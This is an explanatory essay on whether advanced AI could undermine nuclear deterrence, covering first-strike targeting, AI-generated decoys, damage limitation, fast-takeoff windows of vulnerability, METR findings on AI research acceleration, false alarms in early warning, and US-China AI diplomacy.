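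Good algorithms can often solve a problem with a huge number of combinations without checking them one by one. Lin points out that Geist's result applies only to the worst case, and that approximate answers can take far less computation. Approximation would be little help in a splendid first strike, because a nearly complete list of targets could leave out a submarine, but it would be more useful to a state content with destroying most of the arsenal. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's claim that even very advanced AI may be unable to solve the problem, but was not sure he would make so strong a claim.

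Geist's argument about deception is easier to accept. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist describes "fog-of-war machines" that combine AI-generated deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. The defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its decoys in simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess at both. The defender can't be sure the decoys will fool the attacker's software either, but it only has to create doubt, which the attacker would have to remove.

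### What the historical comparisons show

Winter-Levy argued that states do not always use the power they have. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. He said American leaders did not want to fight another war or be the aggressor, and thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike.

This example is strong in one respect, because the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. But it had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Military weakness may explain American restraint as much as ethics or public opinion does.

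He also cited Vietnam and the Taliban, which defeated the United States despite having far worse technology. Weisiger makes the same point about Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States did not lack military power but could not impose the government it wanted. These cases are good evidence that AI would not make foreign countries easy to govern, but weaker evidence that it would not help a state win narrower demands. A government that had lost its nuclear arsenal might give up a disputed island or close an AI laboratory without foreign troops occupying its capital.

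Winter-Levy cites North Korea as a poor state that resists coercion, but it still has its nuclear weapons, so the example is not evidence of what would happen if a rival could destroy them. North Korea also resisted American pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006, and its artillery can reach Seoul. Iran has no nuclear weapons, yet Perry World House reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its program have not succeeded so far. Iran's resistance supports Winter-Levy's general point about the limits of power, but makes it harder to attribute North Korea's defiance to nuclear weapons.

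Winter-Levy was responding to people who expect AI to bring complete worldwide dominance, and he named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang have argued that a rival's progress toward superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike (summarized in Lonergan 2025, *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). Their answer is mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

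Lonergan doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence, because they may not know when a rival is close to building it, and a rival that expects an enormous advantage may accept the punishment. But she thinks threats against data centers, power supplies and access to chips could have some effect. Hendrycks and his coauthors also expect rivals to resist a bid for dominance, so they are closer to Lalwani and Winter-Levy than one might expect from the word "dominance".

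### Two cities or twenty

Supporters of damage limitation reject the assumption, used in the argument so far, that only a perfect strike is worth having. They want to target an enemy's nuclear forces to reduce the harm it could do in return, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy said this has long been US government policy, though most academics think any substantial surviving force deters. He presented the debate as unsettled.

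The best case for damage limitation is that deterrence could fail through an accident or a misjudgment, and a government would then want as few weapons as possible to land on its cities. Rodriguez gave the example of destroying 295 of an enemy's 300 weapons, which she considered very different from facing all 300. To use invented numbers, if the policy reduced the losses in a war from 20 cities to two, it would lower the expected number of cities lost unless it made war at least ten times as likely.

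Supporters also argue that the policy can help prevent war, because American threats to escalate are more credible if a rival believes the United States could limit the damage. That could matter most for allies, since a president might be more willing to risk two American cities than 20 to defend them.

Academics reply that a leader would find losing two cities unbearable, just as they would losing 20. Destroying 90 percent of 300 weapons would still leave 30. The surviving weapons would also tend to come in groups, because one submarine carries many warheads, so nobody could promise a president that the loss would stop at two cities. The rival would also respond, and if it built enough extra weapons to threaten 20 cities again, both countries would have paid for an arms race and gained no protection.

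Some scholars believe technology has long favored the attacker. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and renewed the warning 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

The academic view is more persuasive about whether a leader would start a war in peacetime. Damage limitation matters more in a crisis, when war may seem likely anyway and each side is judging how much risk the other will take. If supporters of damage limitation are right, AI could change how the two sides bargain even if it never makes a splendid first strike possible. Lalwani and Winter-Levy's argument that deterrence will survive does not rule this out.

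### When AI moves faster than rivals can adapt

Lalwani and Winter-Levy's largest concession concerns a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani said this "could really change the calculus" on deterrence and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they think it unlikely.

Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens when one state has turned a breakthrough into a usable capability, and closes once its rival has noticed the breakthrough and responded. The window can open even without a fast takeoff if the rival's bureaucracy is slow.

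Rivals would see new ocean sensors or missile defenses, but they might see no change if a state used better AI to analyze the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. For that kind of advance, *a* could be short and *n* long.

A hidden lead may help a state carry out a surprise attack, but to coerce a rival, the state has to reveal at least some of what it can do, and the rival can then start to respond. Secrecy can also lead to false alarms, because a government that can't see its rival's progress may prepare for a breakthrough that has not happened.

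AI is progressing fast enough to make this more than a remote possibility. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months, a rate of eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the results that November with much longer tasks and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

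AI is also speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

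In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the findings strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research. He sees only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it down.

None of these figures measures what armed forces can do. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations they designed useful, Newsroom America reports. Finding a hidden launcher also requires sensors and secret data, and the enemy would be trying to deceive the software. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more for nuclear risk than how fast AI improves, and expects absorption to take years.

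Winter-Levy likewise expected testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to slow an attacker even after a sudden breakthrough. The same things slow a defender, so the attacker may still have a period of advantage. The defender can still use low-tech countermeasures such as netting, but only if it knows it needs them.

### Why surviving deterrence could still be dangerous

A government that fears such a window may protect its weapons in ways that make accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy mentioned faster launchers, delegated launch authority, and cutting back communications with nuclear forces so that a rival cannot intercept them. Cutting communications makes the forces harder to find, but it could also make mistakes harder to correct. Each side would probably also see the other's precautions as preparations to attack.

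Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the danger depends largely on how secure a state feels. States with more confidence in their second-strike capability have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision, which would give them more reason to adopt launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance.

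This could go wrong in early warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to question a false alarm. Developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones.

He also gives reasons to doubt that states would be so careless. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and militaries test critical systems strictly. He expects the risk to be greatest when people overestimate a new technology, and to fall as their confidence comes to match its performance. But a state that believes its arsenal is already vulnerable may feel it can't wait for that to happen.

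### Lalwani's recommendations and what governments have done

To prepare for a possible fast takeoff, Lalwani recommended hiring officials who understand AI and can turn that knowledge into nuclear policy, and having them talk to the leading AI companies. She also listed four "no-regrets" moves she thinks make sense however quickly AI develops.

**Include AI experts in nuclear policy.** Some discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is happening outside government. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that a July 2026 panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems included people from OpenAI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Arms Control Association. That month, Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts also issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Lalwani asked for AI experts to be present when officials make nuclear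 policy, and neither the panel nor the appeal does that.

**Governments should review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit.** Lalwani was most concerned about cyberattacks and recommended Herbert Lin's book on the subject. A government could do this review in secret, so the lack of a public announcement would be weak evidence that no review had taken place. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked.

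**Governments should be careful with talk of an AI race.** Lalwani warned that describing AI as a wonder weapon that a country must build first could worsen nuclear competition. Governments have mostly ignored this advice. President Trump said in 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

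**Keep communication open and strengthen arms control.** Governments have done more here, at least on communication. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lalwani was on the National Security Council staff for part of that year, but no source connects her with the agreement. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, supports the principle but says states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to it.

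In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on advanced AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Lonergan calls these confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because neither side has to limit its AI or allow verification. They could still reduce the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

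Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, including on how to test models and keep human judgment in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the Straits Times report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, the day before the summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

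Arms control has weakened. New START has expired, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. France announced plans to enlarge its arsenal, and China is still expanding its own. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's buildup for obstructing efforts to extend New START. AI is not the main cause of any of these setbacks, and Perry World House researchers think it may offer a better opening for cooperation than traditional arms control, because governments already worry about its military uses and companies publish some of their testing methods.
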